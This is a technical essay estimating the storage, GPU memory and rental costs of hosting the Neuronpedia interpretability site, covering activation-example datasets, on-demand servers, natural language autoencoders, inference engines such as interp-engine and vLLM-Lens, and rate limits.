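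The dataset is compact because it doesn't repeat the texts for each neuron. Gerstner and Schütze ran the model over 45,734 texts, about 20 million tokens, and published the texts once. For each neuron, the dataset records the highest or lowest values and the number identifying the text where each occurred. It holds 16 of these entries for each of four quantities and each of four combinations of positive and negative inputs, or 256 per neuron. At eight bytes per entry, each neuron would take up about 2 kilobytes, and the model's roughly 352,000 neurons would take up 0.7 gigabytes. At Neuronpedia's 67 kilobytes per feature, they would take up about 24 gigabytes.

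An entry identifies a text but doesn't include the neuron's response to each token, which a page needs to shade the words. Whoever builds the page has to run the model again on the selected texts, though not on the whole corpus. That suits a site with a few pages, but Neuronpedia would need either a GPU for every visit or a more detailed record. It could store the passage's number and the positions and values of the few tokens that activated the feature. This record would take perhaps 100 bytes instead of 1,300, which would save about $600 a month in storage across both copies, on the assumptions above.

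The operator could also keep labels, statistics and embeddings in the database, where visitors search them, and move the examples to files that load when someone opens a feature's page. If the searchable part took 3 kilobytes per feature, 60 million features would need 180 gigabytes of database disk, which would cost about $21 a month instead of $575. Neuronpedia already stores attribution graphs as separate files. With examples, though, the team would have to keep the files consistent with the database whenever it replaced or removed an SAE.

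Stanford NLP, the university's language-processing group, publishes a plain web page for each concept in AxBench, its benchmark of methods for steering models. Neuronpedia's database adds a way to search those concepts. Lin's team added this feature when it brought AxBench to the site, which could then also offer search for other projects.

### Changing and reloading the data

New kinds of research often don't fit a database's existing schema, the description of its tables and what each column contains. In early 2025, according to Lin, the schema was "changing significantly from week to week". Before releasing the code, the team paused most major changes for two months to reorganise and document it. If that took one engineer at an assumed $12,500 a month, it cost $25,000, about as much as a year and a half of the storage and database in the estimate above.

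Adding a database column for a new statistic takes little time, and the column can stay blank for old features. Changing the format of the activation examples is harder because there are billions of them. Even at 20,000 rows per second, rewriting 3 billion rows would take about 42 hours, and the site has to keep working in the meantime. The team also has to update the import and export scripts, the API and the pages that display the data.

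Research in 2026 required several such additions. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced support for models in which most connections are zero. These models needed their own labelling method and a new kind of dashboard with both positive and negative activations. Two months later, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. An attention head moves information between tokens, so its record has to show which token draws on which other one, rather than just a single number per token. There are far fewer heads than features, so most of the cost was probably in programming.

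Neurons can raise the same problem on a larger scale. Gerstner and Schütze argue that neurons in many current models behave differently depending on the signs of their two inputs, so a list of the strongest positive responses leaves out much of what they do. If Neuronpedia stored GLUScope's 256 entries as full examples for each of its 8.6 million neurons, they would take up about 2.9 terabytes, about five times as much as 50 examples per neuron.

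Schema changes require more care now that the code is open source, because other people run copies of the database and write programs that read the exports. Lin promised to be more cautious with such changes and to document them better. Developers who only want to work on the web pages don't have to import any data, because they can connect to the team's shared demonstration database.

Anyone who needs a private copy has to import the data one SAE at a time. According to the README copied by Ecosyste.ms, importing a single SAE for GPT-2 Small can take 30 minutes to an hour. At the average sizes, that SAE has 1.2 million examples in 1.6 gigabytes of files. A 100-megabit connection could download the files in a little over two minutes, so writing the examples to the database probably takes most of the time. At the same pace, one machine would need seven to fifteen weeks to import all 3 billion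 examples from March 2025.

The import tool can't resume after an interruption and doesn't check whether the data is complete. Users have to notice missing data themselves and then download the whole SAE again. Lin's plans in 2025 included automatic retries for generating and uploading activation data, so similar failures were also taking up the team's time.

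## Keeping a model loaded for steering and activation tests

Visitors type a few words into a box whether they are searching the labels or testing a new sentence. A label search only compares the query's 256 numbers with those stored for each label. Even without an index, comparing the query with all 50 million labels takes about 26 billion arithmetic operations, which an ordinary processor can do in about a second.

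Nobody could compute the activations for every possible sentence in advance. Gemma 2's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{54}$ possible texts of ten tokens. Neuronpedia therefore offers a second kind of search, which runs the visitor's text through a model and lists the features that respond most. *Announcing Neuronpedia* gave this search and the testing of single features as the reasons for running model servers.

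A site can work without servers that keep a model loaded, but only for browsing. A new local copy of Neuronpedia has none connected, according to the README that Ecosyste.ms copied.

### What each request needs

Live inference doesn't strictly require a GPU, and the README includes commands for running the inference server on a CPU. Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, an early grant proposal for Neuronpedia, says the "tiny" GPT-2 Small "can sort of be run on CPU", while the larger GPT-2 XL would need a GPU.

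A large model runs slowly from ordinary memory because the processor has to read all of the model's weights to write each token. At an assumed 100 gigabytes per second, Gemma 2 2B could write a 48-token reply in 2.5 seconds, but Meta's Llama 3.3 70B would need more than a minute. The memory on the GPUs priced below is seven to eighty times as fast.

An activation test needs the model only up to the feature's layer. For a feature at layer 12, the server can stop after that layer and multiply the activations by the feature's row of $W_{enc}$, which has 2,304 numbers for Gemma 2 2B. With a TopK SAE, the server needs the whole encoder even to test one feature, and a search across all features needs the whole encoder of every SAE it covers.

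Steering needs every layer of the model, because the model has to write a reply, but it needs only one direction from the SAE. Neuronpedia also lets users steer without an SAE by uploading their own vector as a list of numbers, with a layer and a strength. The site's alternatives to simple addition also use a single direction. One multiplies the part of the activations along that direction by the chosen strength, and another caps it.

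In principle, a server could keep the SAEs on disk and fetch one direction at a time. The server in the README loads complete SAEs when it starts, which takes more memory but allows searches across all features.

### Counting the memory

The memory that a server needs is the sum of four items:

$$G = G_{weights} + G_{SAE} + G_{cache} + G_{overhead}$$

The memory needed to hold a model's weights is the number of parameters $P$ times the bytes per parameter $b$. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 2.6 billion parameters needs 5.2 gigabytes and one with 70.6 billion needs 141 gigabytes.

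An SAE's encoder and decoder matrices each hold $d$ numbers per feature, where $d$ is the activation size. For SAEs of width $M$ at $n$ layers,

$$G_{SAE} \approx 2 \times d \times M \times n \times b$$

An SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B takes up only 0.15 gigabytes at two bytes per number, but the size grows in proportion to the number of features. The SAE with 1,048,576 features for the same model would take up 9.7 gigabytes, almost twice as much as the model itself.

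The third item is the KV cache. When a model writes a token, its attention heads look back at all the earlier tokens. The server stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, the keys and the values, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. For $L$ layers and $T$ tokens of text in progress,

$$G_{cache} = 2 \times L \times H_{kv} \times d_{head} \times T \times b$$

where $d_{head}$ is the length of each list and $H_{kv}$ is the number of separate sets of keys and values in a layer. NAIRR's *GPU Estimate*, a guide for researchers who apply to the US government's National AI Research Resource for computing time, uses the number of attention heads instead of $H_{kv}$. That is correct for older models, but in many newer ones several heads share a set. Llama 3.3 70B has 64 heads and 8 sets, so its cache takes up 0.33 megabytes per token instead of 2.6.

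The cache takes little memory for a short steering request, but it can become the largest use of memory when many people hold long conversations. In an example from humanharness' *VRAM & KV-cache Calculator*, a compressed 70B model has 33 gigabytes of weights and needs 80 gigabytes of cache for eight texts of 32,768 tokens each. A feature site can reduce the cache it needs by limiting the length of texts.

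The last item, overhead, covers working space and the GPU's own software. NAIRR estimates it as 15% of the weights and cache, plus 1 gigabyte. Modular's *Calculating GPU memory for LLMs* suggests allowing 10% to 30% of the weights' size for everything else, including the cache, but calls this only a shortcut. NAIRR's rule overestimates memory use for small models. For a test of GPT-2 Large with a few hundred tokens, it gives a total of about 3 gigabytes, but the reported GPU memory use was 1.8 gigabytes.

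The estimates below use the models' published dimensions, two bytes per number and 8,000 tokens of text in progress, such as eight conversations of 1,000 tokens. The Gemma models have one SAE of width 16,384 at every layer. For Llama, the table includes the SAE that Goodfire trained at layer 50. Its feature numbers on Neuronpedia run past 65,000, which suggests a width of 65,536.

| Gigabytes | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
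|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 5.2 | 54 | 141 |
| SAEs | 3.9 (26 layers) | 21.8 (62 layers) | 2.1 (1 layer) |
| KV cache | 0.9 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Overhead | 1.9 | 9.7 | 22.6 |
| Total | 12 | 90 | 168 |
| Total with one-byte weights | 9 | 59 | 87 |

Gemma 3 27B needs more cache than the larger Llama because it has 16 sets of keys and values per layer. Its figure is an upper limit for long texts, since most of its layers attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens.

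The number of layers with SAEs affects memory use as much as the size of the model does. If Llama had an SAE like Goodfire's at all 80 layers, the SAEs would take up 172 gigabytes, more than the model's weights. Gemma Scope 2's SAEs with 262,144 features, one for each layer of Gemma 3 27B, would take up about 350 gigabytes. An operator who offers live searches over such a set has to load the SAEs for a few layers at a time or rent several times as many GPUs.

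Storing each weight in one byte instead of two nearly halves the total for Llama. This compression, called quantisation, rounds the weights, which slightly changes the activations. The SAEs were trained on the original model's activations, so an operator has to check that their features still respond the same way.

### What the memory costs to rent

In November 2025, a hobbyist built a steering site for Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and needed 20 to 30 gigabytes of GPU memory. That agrees with NAIRR's rule, which gives 26 gigabytes for a 7B model with 8,000 tokens of text. Across three rental companies, prices averaged about 2 cents per gigabyte per hour. A month has about 730 hours, so

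$$20 \times \$0.02 \times 730 = \$292, \qquad 30 \times \$0.02 \times 730 = \$438$$

The hobbyist chose a 48-gigabyte A40 GPU for 40 cents an hour, or $292 a month. The same card cost half as much if the provider could take it back at any time, an arrangement that suits a demonstration better than a public service.

By August 2026, the price of the A40 had risen to 44 cents. Hivenet's *RunPod pricing complete guide to GPU cloud costs* lists prices taken from Runpod's website on 20 August. Hivenet sells competing services, but its H100 price matches Runpod's own page. The last two columns are calculated from the listed prices.

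| GPU | Memory | Price per hour | Cents per GB per hour | Price per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | 24 GB | $0.27 | 1.1 | $197 |
| A40 | 48 GB | $0.44 | 0.9 | $321 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | $0.74 | 3.1 | $540 |
| A100 PCIe | 80 GB | $1.39 | 1.7 | $1,015 |
| H100 PCIe | 80 GB | $2.89 | 3.6 | $2,110 |
| H200 | 141 GB | $4.59 | 3.3 | $3,351 |
| B300 | 288 GB | $7.89 | 2.7 | $5,760 |

Two cents per gigabyte is still a fair average, but the price depends heavily on the card and also on who owns the machine. Runpod rents the H100 from $1.99 an hour in its Community Cloud and $2.89 in its Secure Cloud.

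At two cents per gigabyte per hour, the 168 gigabytes for Llama 3.3 70B would cost about $2,460 a month, but operators have to rent whole cards. Four A40s have 192 gigabytes in total and cost $1,285 a month, four A100s cost $4,059, and a single B300 costs $5,760. With one-byte weights, the model would fit on two A40s for $642 a month, with little room to spare, or on two A100s for $2,029.

The cheapest cards are also slow. Each new token requires reading 141 gigabytes of weights, so a 48-token reply takes at least 2.4 seconds on four A40s and 0.9 seconds on a B300 (estimated from the cards' published memory speeds). Splitting a model over several cards adds delay because the cards must exchange results at every layer.

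Gemma 2 2B fits on an A5000, which costs $197 a month, and leaves half of the card's memory free. Gemma 3 27B with its 62 SAEs is slightly too large for one 80-gigabyte card, so it needs two A100s, which cost $2,029 a month. One A100 would be enough if the operator used one-byte weights or loaded SAEs for only a few layers.

### Choosing a GPU for Qwen 3.6-27B

Neuronpedia runs its models with a program called interp-engine. Because a server crashes if it runs out of GPU memory and wastes money if it has far too much, interp-engine comes with a sizing tool called GPU-sizer. Lin demonstrates it with Qwen 3.6-27B. He selects vllm-static, the engine's fastest mode, which uses more GPU memory than the others. He also asks for access to two points where the engine can read or change the model's activations: attn, in the attention part of a layer, and resid_post, at the layer's end.

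GPU-sizer then picks the smallest single-GPU configuration that fits. It shows how much memory the weights and other items take up, estimates the cache size and how many requests the server can handle at once, and gives the code to load the model. It also works for private models if the user provides an access token.

Readers can follow most of this calculation by hand using NAIRR's rule. The weights take up 54 gigabytes, and overhead brings the total to 63 before the model processes any input, which is too much for a 48-gigabyte card. An 80-gigabyte card has 17 gigabytes left for the cache, or just under 15 after the cache's own overhead.

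Interp-engine is built on vLLM, an open-source serving program that gives all the memory left after loading to the KV cache, according to Vultr's *GPU memory profiling*. At NAIRR's cautious allowance of 1 gigabyte per thousand tokens, the 15 gigabytes left on an A100 hold about 14 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. A 141-gigabyte H200 would hold about 67. The H200 costs 3.3 times as much as the A100 but has room for 4.6 times as many conversations, because the weights take up the same space on either card. It is therefore better value for a busy model, but a waste of money for one that is used only once every few minutes.

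This estimate leaves out the extra memory for vllm-static and for activations. A feature site may need to keep activations that ordinary chat services discard as soon as the next layer has used them. For Gemma 3 27B, which is about the same size, storing the activations at one point in every layer takes 0.67 megabytes per token, more than the KV cache. A server can save most of that space by reading activations only from the layers a visitor asks about.

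### Cost per request

If an always-on server costs $p$ per hour and serves $n$ requests in that hour, each request costs

$$c = \frac{p}{n}$$

The table applies this to the three models. The third row is Neuronpedia's hourly limit on steering requests for one user, and the last row is ten users at that limit.

| Requests per hour | Gemma 2 2B on an A5000 | Gemma 3 27B on two A100s | Llama 3.3 70B on a B300 |
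|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27¢ | $2.78 | $7.89 |
| 10 | 2.7¢ | 28¢ | 79¢ |
| 240 | 0.1¢ | 1.2¢ | 3.3¢ |
| 2,400 | 0.01¢ | 0.1¢ | 0.3¢ |

The cost per request depends on how much a loaded model is used. One heavy user can make it low even for a 70B model, while in a quiet hour it can be high even for a 2B model. A site with many models also divides its traffic among them. If all 100,000 API calls on Neuronpedia's record day had needed a GPU and had been spread evenly over 20 loaded models (an assumed number), each model would have received about 208 an hour, which is below the hourly limit for a single user.

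Saving results avoids part of this cost. According to Neuronpedia's privacy policy, the site saves searches that run a visitor's text through a model, as it does with steered replies. Storing a million results would cost about 23 cents a month at the disk price assumed earlier for the database, if each takes two kilobytes. Saved results also remain available when the GPU is busy or off.

### Starting a server on request

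With an on-demand service such as Runpod Serverless, the operator pays for the GPU only while a server is running. According to Hackceleration's *How much does RunPod cost?*, Runpod bills for the time the server takes to start, the time it spends on the request and, by default, five more seconds in case another request follows.

The hourly price is higher, though. An A100 costs $2.72 on these terms, compared with $1.39 when rented continuously, and a B300 costs $11.99 instead of $7.89. The operator must also store the weights where a new server can reach them, which costs about $10 a month for Llama 3.3 70B at Runpod's price of $0.07 per gigabyte per month.

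If a model isn't already loaded, the visitor has to wait while its weights load. According to the README, restarting Neuronpedia's inference server is slow because the server reloads the model and all of its SAEs. *NNsight and NDIF*, a paper on tools for studying the insides of large models, reports that setup time on a researcher's own computing node grows almost in proportion to model size. NDIF is a shared service that keeps models loaded, so its users don't have to wait for them to load.

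The estimates below assume that the disk reads at two gigabytes per second and that a steering request takes three seconds once the model has loaded.

| | Gemma 2 2B (one 24 GB card) | Gemma 3 27B (two A100s) | Llama 3.3 70B (one B300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on, per hour | $0.27 | $2.78 | $7.89 |
| On request, per hour of running time | $0.75 | $5.44 | $11.99 |
| Loading time | 5 seconds | 38 seconds | 72 seconds |
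| One isolated request | 0.3¢ | 7¢ | 27¢ |
| Isolated requests per hour at which always-on is cheaper | about 100 | about 40 | about 30 |

Real waits are longer because the provider first has to find a free GPU and start the software, but starting on request is still cheaper for a model that gets a few visitors a day. Ten isolated requests a day to Llama would cost about $80 a month instead of $5,760. Many visitors would accept the short wait for Gemma 2 2B, but an always-on server for it costs so little that starting on request wouldn't save much.

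A longer delay before shutdown would spare more visitors the wait, at a price. Suppose that requests arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and that the server shuts down after $\tau$ hours without one. Ignoring the time spent loading and answering, the chance that a visitor finds the server running is

$$w = 1 - e^{-\lambda \tau}$$

The server also runs for the same share $w$ of the time. With six requests an hour and a five-second delay, fewer than 1% of visitors find it running. With a ten-minute delay, 63% do, and the operator pays for 63% of the hours.

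A B300 costs two-thirds as much per hour when it is always on as it does on request, so leaving it on is cheaper if the operator wants more than two-thirds of visitors to avoid the wait. For an A100, the threshold is about half. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, but someone who steers a model usually tries several strengths in a row. Only the first of those requests has to wait, so keeping the model loaded for a few minutes after each request works better than the formula predicts.

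Some services combine the two arrangements. On an older Runpod price list, an A100 "active" worker, which never shuts down, costs about a fifth less per second than a "flex" worker, which does. An operator could keep one active worker for ordinary traffic and let flex workers start when it is full. For most of a feature site's models, though, even one permanent server has far more capacity than visitors use.

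### Tools that need no stored examples

An SAE feature is a direction in the activations and has no label, so interpreting it requires stored examples. In 2026, Neuronpedia added two tools that produce words directly from the activations. These tools don't need a corpus search or a dashboard for every feature, but they need a model loaded whenever they process a new text.

The Jacobian lens shows which concepts a model seems to represent at each token. In an example from Neuronpedia, a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the lens ranks "spiders" first, although the word isn't in the question. Each model needs its own lens, which has to be fitted once. Neuronpedia provides fitted lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is Llama 70B, and accepts contributions of more lenses.

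To use a lens, the server keeps the model and the fitted lens in memory. Visitors can also use the lens to steer the model or swap one concept for another, which requires all the layers. Assuming a lens has one $d \times d$ matrix per layer, stored at two bytes per number, I estimate it would take up about 0.3 gigabytes for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7 gigabytes for a Llama 70B model. That would add less than a tenth to the memory used by the weights, so a site that already runs a model for steering could keep the lens loaded at little extra cost.

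Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) take up much more memory. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two more networks from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, writes a description of one token's activations. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

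The verbalizer is as large as the original model. The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one the activations come from, which is layer 41 of 62 for Gemma 3 27B. *NLA Models*, kitft's collection of downloadable NLAs, lists a verbalizer with 27 billion parameters and a reconstructor with 19 billion for that model. The pair for Llama 3.3 70B has 71 billion and 47 billion.

Neuronpedia's *nla-gemma3-27b-av-FP8*, a compressed copy of the Gemma verbalizer, comes with instructions for saving memory. The server stores the verbalizer and the original model in one byte per parameter and the reconstructor in half a byte. It also removes the layers of the original model that the NLA doesn't read. The table estimates how much memory the weights would take, assuming that the shortened model is as large as the reconstructor and that the same method works for Llama.

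| Gigabytes of weights | Gemma 3 27B, two bytes | Gemma 3 27B, compressed | Llama 3.3 70B, two bytes | Llama 3.3 70B, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54 | 19 | 141 | 47 |
| Verbalizer | 54 | 27 | 142 | 71 |
| Reconstructor | 38 | 10 | 94 | 24 |
| Total | 146 | 56 | 377 | 142 |

With overhead, the full Llama set would need two B300s at about $11,500 a month, while the compressed set would fit on one. The compressed Gemma set might barely fit on an A100 for $1,015, although Neuronpedia lists this setup as a multi-GPU layout. Compressing the verbalizer in advance also lowers peak memory use at startup, because the server never loads the two-byte version.

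Each of these savings has a drawback. A model without its last layers can supply activations but can't write replies, so a chat tool needs a complete copy somewhere else. Visitors can read descriptions without the reconstructor, but the site couldn't score how much of the activations a description captures, and visitors couldn't steer by editing the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 this way. They changed a rabbit to a mouse in a description of its activations, which altered the model's planned rhyme in about half of their attempts.

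An NLA request also takes far more work than a steering request, because the NLA writes about 500 tokens for each token it explains. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, set a default limit of 120 requests per user per hour, with up to 16 tokens to explain in each. One user could therefore request about 960,000 tokens of explanation in an hour. By comparison, 240 steering requests with two 48-token replies each produce about 23,000 tokens.

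Training an NLA costs far less than serving it for a year. The main training stage for the Gemma 3 27B NLA took 16 H100s a day and a half, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at Runpod's price for the PCIe version. Keeping the uncompressed NLA loaded on a B300 would cost more than three times that each month. The storage and database for all of Neuronpedia's features cost about $1,340 a month in the earlier estimate, so hosting a single NLA can cost more than storing the whole collection of examples.

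NLAs might eventually make some of those examples unnecessary. When Lin and Chanin gave the direction of an SAE feature to Gemma's verbalizer, it sometimes produced a label similar to the usual method's without a corpus search. They note that the verbalizer is cheaper to run than a leading commercial model. But they write that they "have no idea why this (sometimes) works", and the reconstructor's scores were almost always very poor.

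Stored examples still have an advantage as evidence, because a visitor who doubts an SAE feature's label can read the passages that activate it. An NLA's description may contain invented details, such as the name of a king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends looking for themes instead of relying on single claims, and checking conclusions with other methods. Checking each further token for a recurring theme requires the GPU to generate another 500 tokens, whereas displaying another stored passage costs almost nothing.

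## Serving more requests from each GPU

The cost of a request to a loaded model depends on how many requests the server can answer at once. Chat services use very efficient software to handle many requests together. A feature site cannot simply install that software, because much of the software's speed comes from running through the model's layers without stopping, and researchers read and change activations between layers.

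### How fast engines work

To write one token, a GPU reads the model's weights from its memory and does a little arithmetic with each. The reading takes far longer than the arithmetic. If several requests are in progress, however, one reading can serve them all. With $B$ requests in progress, the time for each to gain one token is roughly

$$t \approx \max\left(\frac{bP}{\beta},\ \frac{2PB}{F}\right)$$

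where $P$ is the number of parameters, $b$ the bytes per parameter, $\beta$ the bytes the GPU reads per second and $F$ its operations per second. The two terms are equal when $B = bF/2\beta$. An A100 reads about 2 trillion bytes per second, so with two-byte weights and the 100 trillion operations per second assumed earlier, $B$ is 50. Fifty visitors can therefore get their replies in about the same time as one, whatever the size of the model. This estimate leaves out the KV cache, which the GPU has to read separately for each request. It also applies only to models that use all their weights for every token.

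Engines such as vLLM and SGLang add new requests to the running batch at the next token and remove finished ones immediately, whereas in a fixed batch a short reply has to wait for the longest one. They also split long prompts so that one visitor's document doesn't hold up everyone else. *Throughputmaxxing*, a post by the AI inference company Doubleword, gives settings for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model. One server with four GPUs handles up to 2,048 requests together but processes at most 8,192 tokens per step. A 30,000-token prompt would need at least four steps, and other replies can continue in between.

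A GPU can also lose time waiting for instructions. The processor normally sends a separate instruction for each small operation, and the GPU may finish one before the next arrives. According to the vLLM project's guide to its internals, the engine avoids most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of GPU work during trial runs at startup, for several batch sizes, and replaying it later.

In standard research libraries, a researcher attaches a small function, called a hook, to a point in the model, and Python runs it each time the model reaches that point. During a replay, no Python runs between the layers, so an ordinary hook doesn't run. Turning off recording solves this but makes the engine slower. A faster solution is to include the copying of activations in the recording. The GPU then writes them to a reserved area of its own memory, and a separate process collects them, much as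 in Goodfire's version of SGLang.

Merging requests sends the tokens of many visitors through the model together. The engine has to track which tokens belong to which visitor, or one visitor's steering would change another's reply.

Engines also save work by reusing the keys and values of an opening passage that several prompts share. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, lists this reuse among the engine's features for DeepSeek-V4. On a feature site, reuse can give wrong results. Reused tokens don't pass through the model again, so they produce no activations to read. Steering the prompt at layer 20 also changes the keys and values in every later layer, so a steered reply can't safely reuse those of the default reply.

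With these problems solved, steering itself adds little time. *vLLM Hook*, the developers' presentation of IBM's plug-in for vLLM, includes a test on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Steering took about 25 seconds with Hugging Face Transformers, the standard open-source library for running models. With vLLM, the test took about 2.7 seconds with or without steering.

### Neuronpedia's interp-engine

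In January 2026, Neuronpedia ran several of its models with nnsight, a research library from the NDIF team. These models included gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). By the end of August, Neuronpedia had moved all of its production work to interp-engine.

The new engine can read or change activations at 34 points in a model. According to Lin, standard vLLM supports only the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Neuronpedia needs more than that because its transcoders and many of its SAEs read other points. The 34 points have the same names in every model, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, so the team no longer needs special code for each model.

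Lin's team compared the engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models, and found and helped fix several errors in those tools. Accuracy matters on a feature site because a live test should agree with the stored examples, which often come from different software.

On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, interp-engine had over 40 times the throughput of Transformers. In a demonstration of the Jacobian lens on the same model, it finished the same text only about seven times as fast as Transformers. Lin's announcement doesn't give the hardware or batch sizes for either figure, so readers have to infer why they differ.

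The most likely reason is that the figures measure different things. Throughput counts the tokens written for all requests together, while a demonstration shows how long one person waits. In *SGLang vs DwarfStar vs vLLM+DSpark* (2026), Helix, a company that runs coding agents, served DeepSeek-V4-Flash with vLLM on eight GPUs. A single request received 204 tokens per second, and all requests together received 946, or 4.6 times as many. If Transformers gained nothing from handling several requests at once, an engine seven times as fast for a single request would have about 32 times (7 × 4.6) the throughput of Transformers on that server, which is not far from 40.

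Work that both programs do at the same speed would also narrow the gap. The lens has to rank the model's vocabulary at many layers for every token. If 12% of the Transformers run went to work that interp-engine does no faster, then speeding up the rest by a factor of 40 would shorten the whole run by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.12 + 0.88/40} \approx 7$$

Either figure also depends on how well Transformers runs this model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and an unusual form of attention, for which the SGLang team wrote special code. A smaller, more conventional model would probably gain less from interp-engine. Even engines designed for speed differed widely on the same machine. Helix began with DwarfStar at 122 tokens per second, moved to SGLang at 653, and reached 946 with vLLM.

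### vLLM-Lens and very large models

vLLM-Lens, a plug-in that its developers released through the UK government's GitHub account, has more detailed timings. The developers generated 1,000 replies with OPT-30B, an older Meta model, and saved the activations of one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular research library. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without any saving of activations.

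For Transformers and TransformerLens, the developers started with batches of 512 and halved them until the run fitted in memory. The factor of eight therefore reflects more than the gain from answering many requests at once instead of one, and it is a better guide than Lin's 40 to what an ordinary model might gain. The comparison is biased toward vLLM-Lens, which the developers had tuned on the same computing cluster. vLLM-Lens was also 10.6 times as fast as nnsight's vLLM version at the time, but a version of nnsight then in development matched it on one GPU.

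vLLM merges requests into batches, so the plug-in uses vLLM's records of where each request begins and ends to apply steering only to the tokens of requests that specify it. Different requests in one batch can use different methods, which suits Neuronpedia's steering tool because it generates replies from both the default and steered models. When several GPUs share each layer's work, all of them must apply the steering, but only one needs to save the activations because each GPU holds the same residual stream.

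The developers also timed a complete experiment on much larger models. They applied three lie detectors to the models' activations on 371 sample texts. The last column below is the GPU time multiplied by Runpod's price for an H100.

| Model | Parameters | H100 GPUs | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1 min 58 s | $0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 4 | 1 min 56 s | $0.37 |
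| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3 min 22 s | $2.59 |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5 min 43 s | $5.51 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4 min 26 s | $3.42 |

So a researcher can run such an experiment on a trillion-parameter model for a few dollars, plus the time it takes to load the model. Keeping the same 16 GPUs ready for visitors would cost about $33,800 a month.

The main limitation of vLLM-Lens is that it works only with the residual stream. This is enough for most steering, lie detectors and SAEs that read the end of a layer, but not for transcoders or pages about single attention heads. The developers plan to extend it as they find more uses, and report that coding agents can add support for other points in the model fairly easily. Neuronpedia already offers tools that need those points, so it has a good reason to maintain its own engine.

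### Rationing a free service

A free service with an open API can get more requests than it can handle, no matter how fast its engine is. Neuronpedia reuses old results and limits how much each person can request, whereas most companies would charge for heavy use.

Saving results for reuse is the cheapest of these methods. According to Neuronpedia's privacy policy, saved results avoid a ten-second wait, but that figure dates from January 2025 and the new engine has probably shortened the wait. Reuse still matters when many people view the same result. If 1,000 people open a link to the same steered chat, and each reply would take three seconds to generate, the saved copy spares the GPU about 50 minutes of work. The steering tool's presets also come with saved examples, so newcomers can see what steering does before they use any GPU time.

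Reuse doesn't help with new questions, so the site limits these by the hour. Neuronpedia allows each person 240 steering requests an hour, or one every 15 seconds. A server that took three seconds per request and handled them one at a time could serve 1,200 an hour, enough for five people at the limit. If it could handle seven requests at a time without slowing down, it could serve 35 people at the limit.

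This kind of limit protects the site from a single busy program but not from many people using it at once. If 100 people each send 60 requests in the hour after an announcement, nobody comes near the limit, but the server receives 6,000 requests. The operator then has to add GPUs or let people wait.

The number of requests is also a poor measure of work unless the site limits their length. A reply of 480 tokens takes about ten times as long to generate as one of 48. When Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B, its largest model up to that point, in November 2025, it let users send up to four prompts in one request, with a maximum of 256 tokens each. Sending prompts together is efficient because the GPU can read the weights once for all four, and the limits keep the job short. Goodfire's SAE reads layer 50 of the model's 80, so a full request takes about 90 trillion operations, or just under a second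 of GPU time at the assumed rate.

These limits slow research that compares many cases. At 240 an hour, 10,000 steering requests take almost 42 hours. Researchers can avoid the delay with the free higher limit, which Lin grants for a set period. If the server handled the same 10,000 requests one at a time, they would use about eight GPU-hours, worth less than $12 on an A100. If the model is already loaded and has few other visitors, the requests add almost nothing to the site's costs. The set period also lets the operator know when to expect the extra load.

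Lin wrote in August 2026 that interp-engine's speed allows the site to increase its rate limits and maximum number of tokens. These limits should rise as the engine improves.

### From 100,000 calls to a number of GPUs

Traffic alone is a poor guide to the number of GPUs needed. On its record day in June 2025, Neuronpedia received 100,000 API calls, an average of 1.16 per second. Many of these calls may not have needed a GPU, since a program that reads the stored pages of 100,000 features makes as many calls and uses only the database. Calls also arrive unevenly. If all of that day's calls had come within 2.4 hours, the rate during that time would have been ten times the average.

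Let $\lambda$ be the average number of calls per second, $k$ the ratio of the peak to the average, $g$ the share of calls that need a GPU, and $s$ the seconds each of those takes. The number of requests in progress at the peak is $\lambda k g s$. If each GPU can handle $B$ requests together and the operator plans to use a share $u$ of that capacity, the number of GPUs is

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\lambda\,k\,g\,s}{B\,u} \right\rceil$$

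where the brackets mean rounding up. The operator needs some spare capacity because visitors arrive at random. For a server that handles one request at a time, with requests of varying length, the average time from asking to receiving an answer is $s/(1-u)$. A three-second request takes six seconds in all at 50% use, ten at 70% and thirty at 90%.

The following estimates assume three seconds per request, a peak of ten times the average and 70% use. They also assume that all the GPU work goes to one model of 27 billion parameters, such as Qwen 3.6-27B. An A100 running that model has room for about 14 conversations of 1,000 tokens, and each steering request produces two replies, so $B$ is 7.

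| Share of calls that need a GPU | In progress on average | In progress at the peak | GPUs, one request at a time | GPUs, seven at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3 | 1 |
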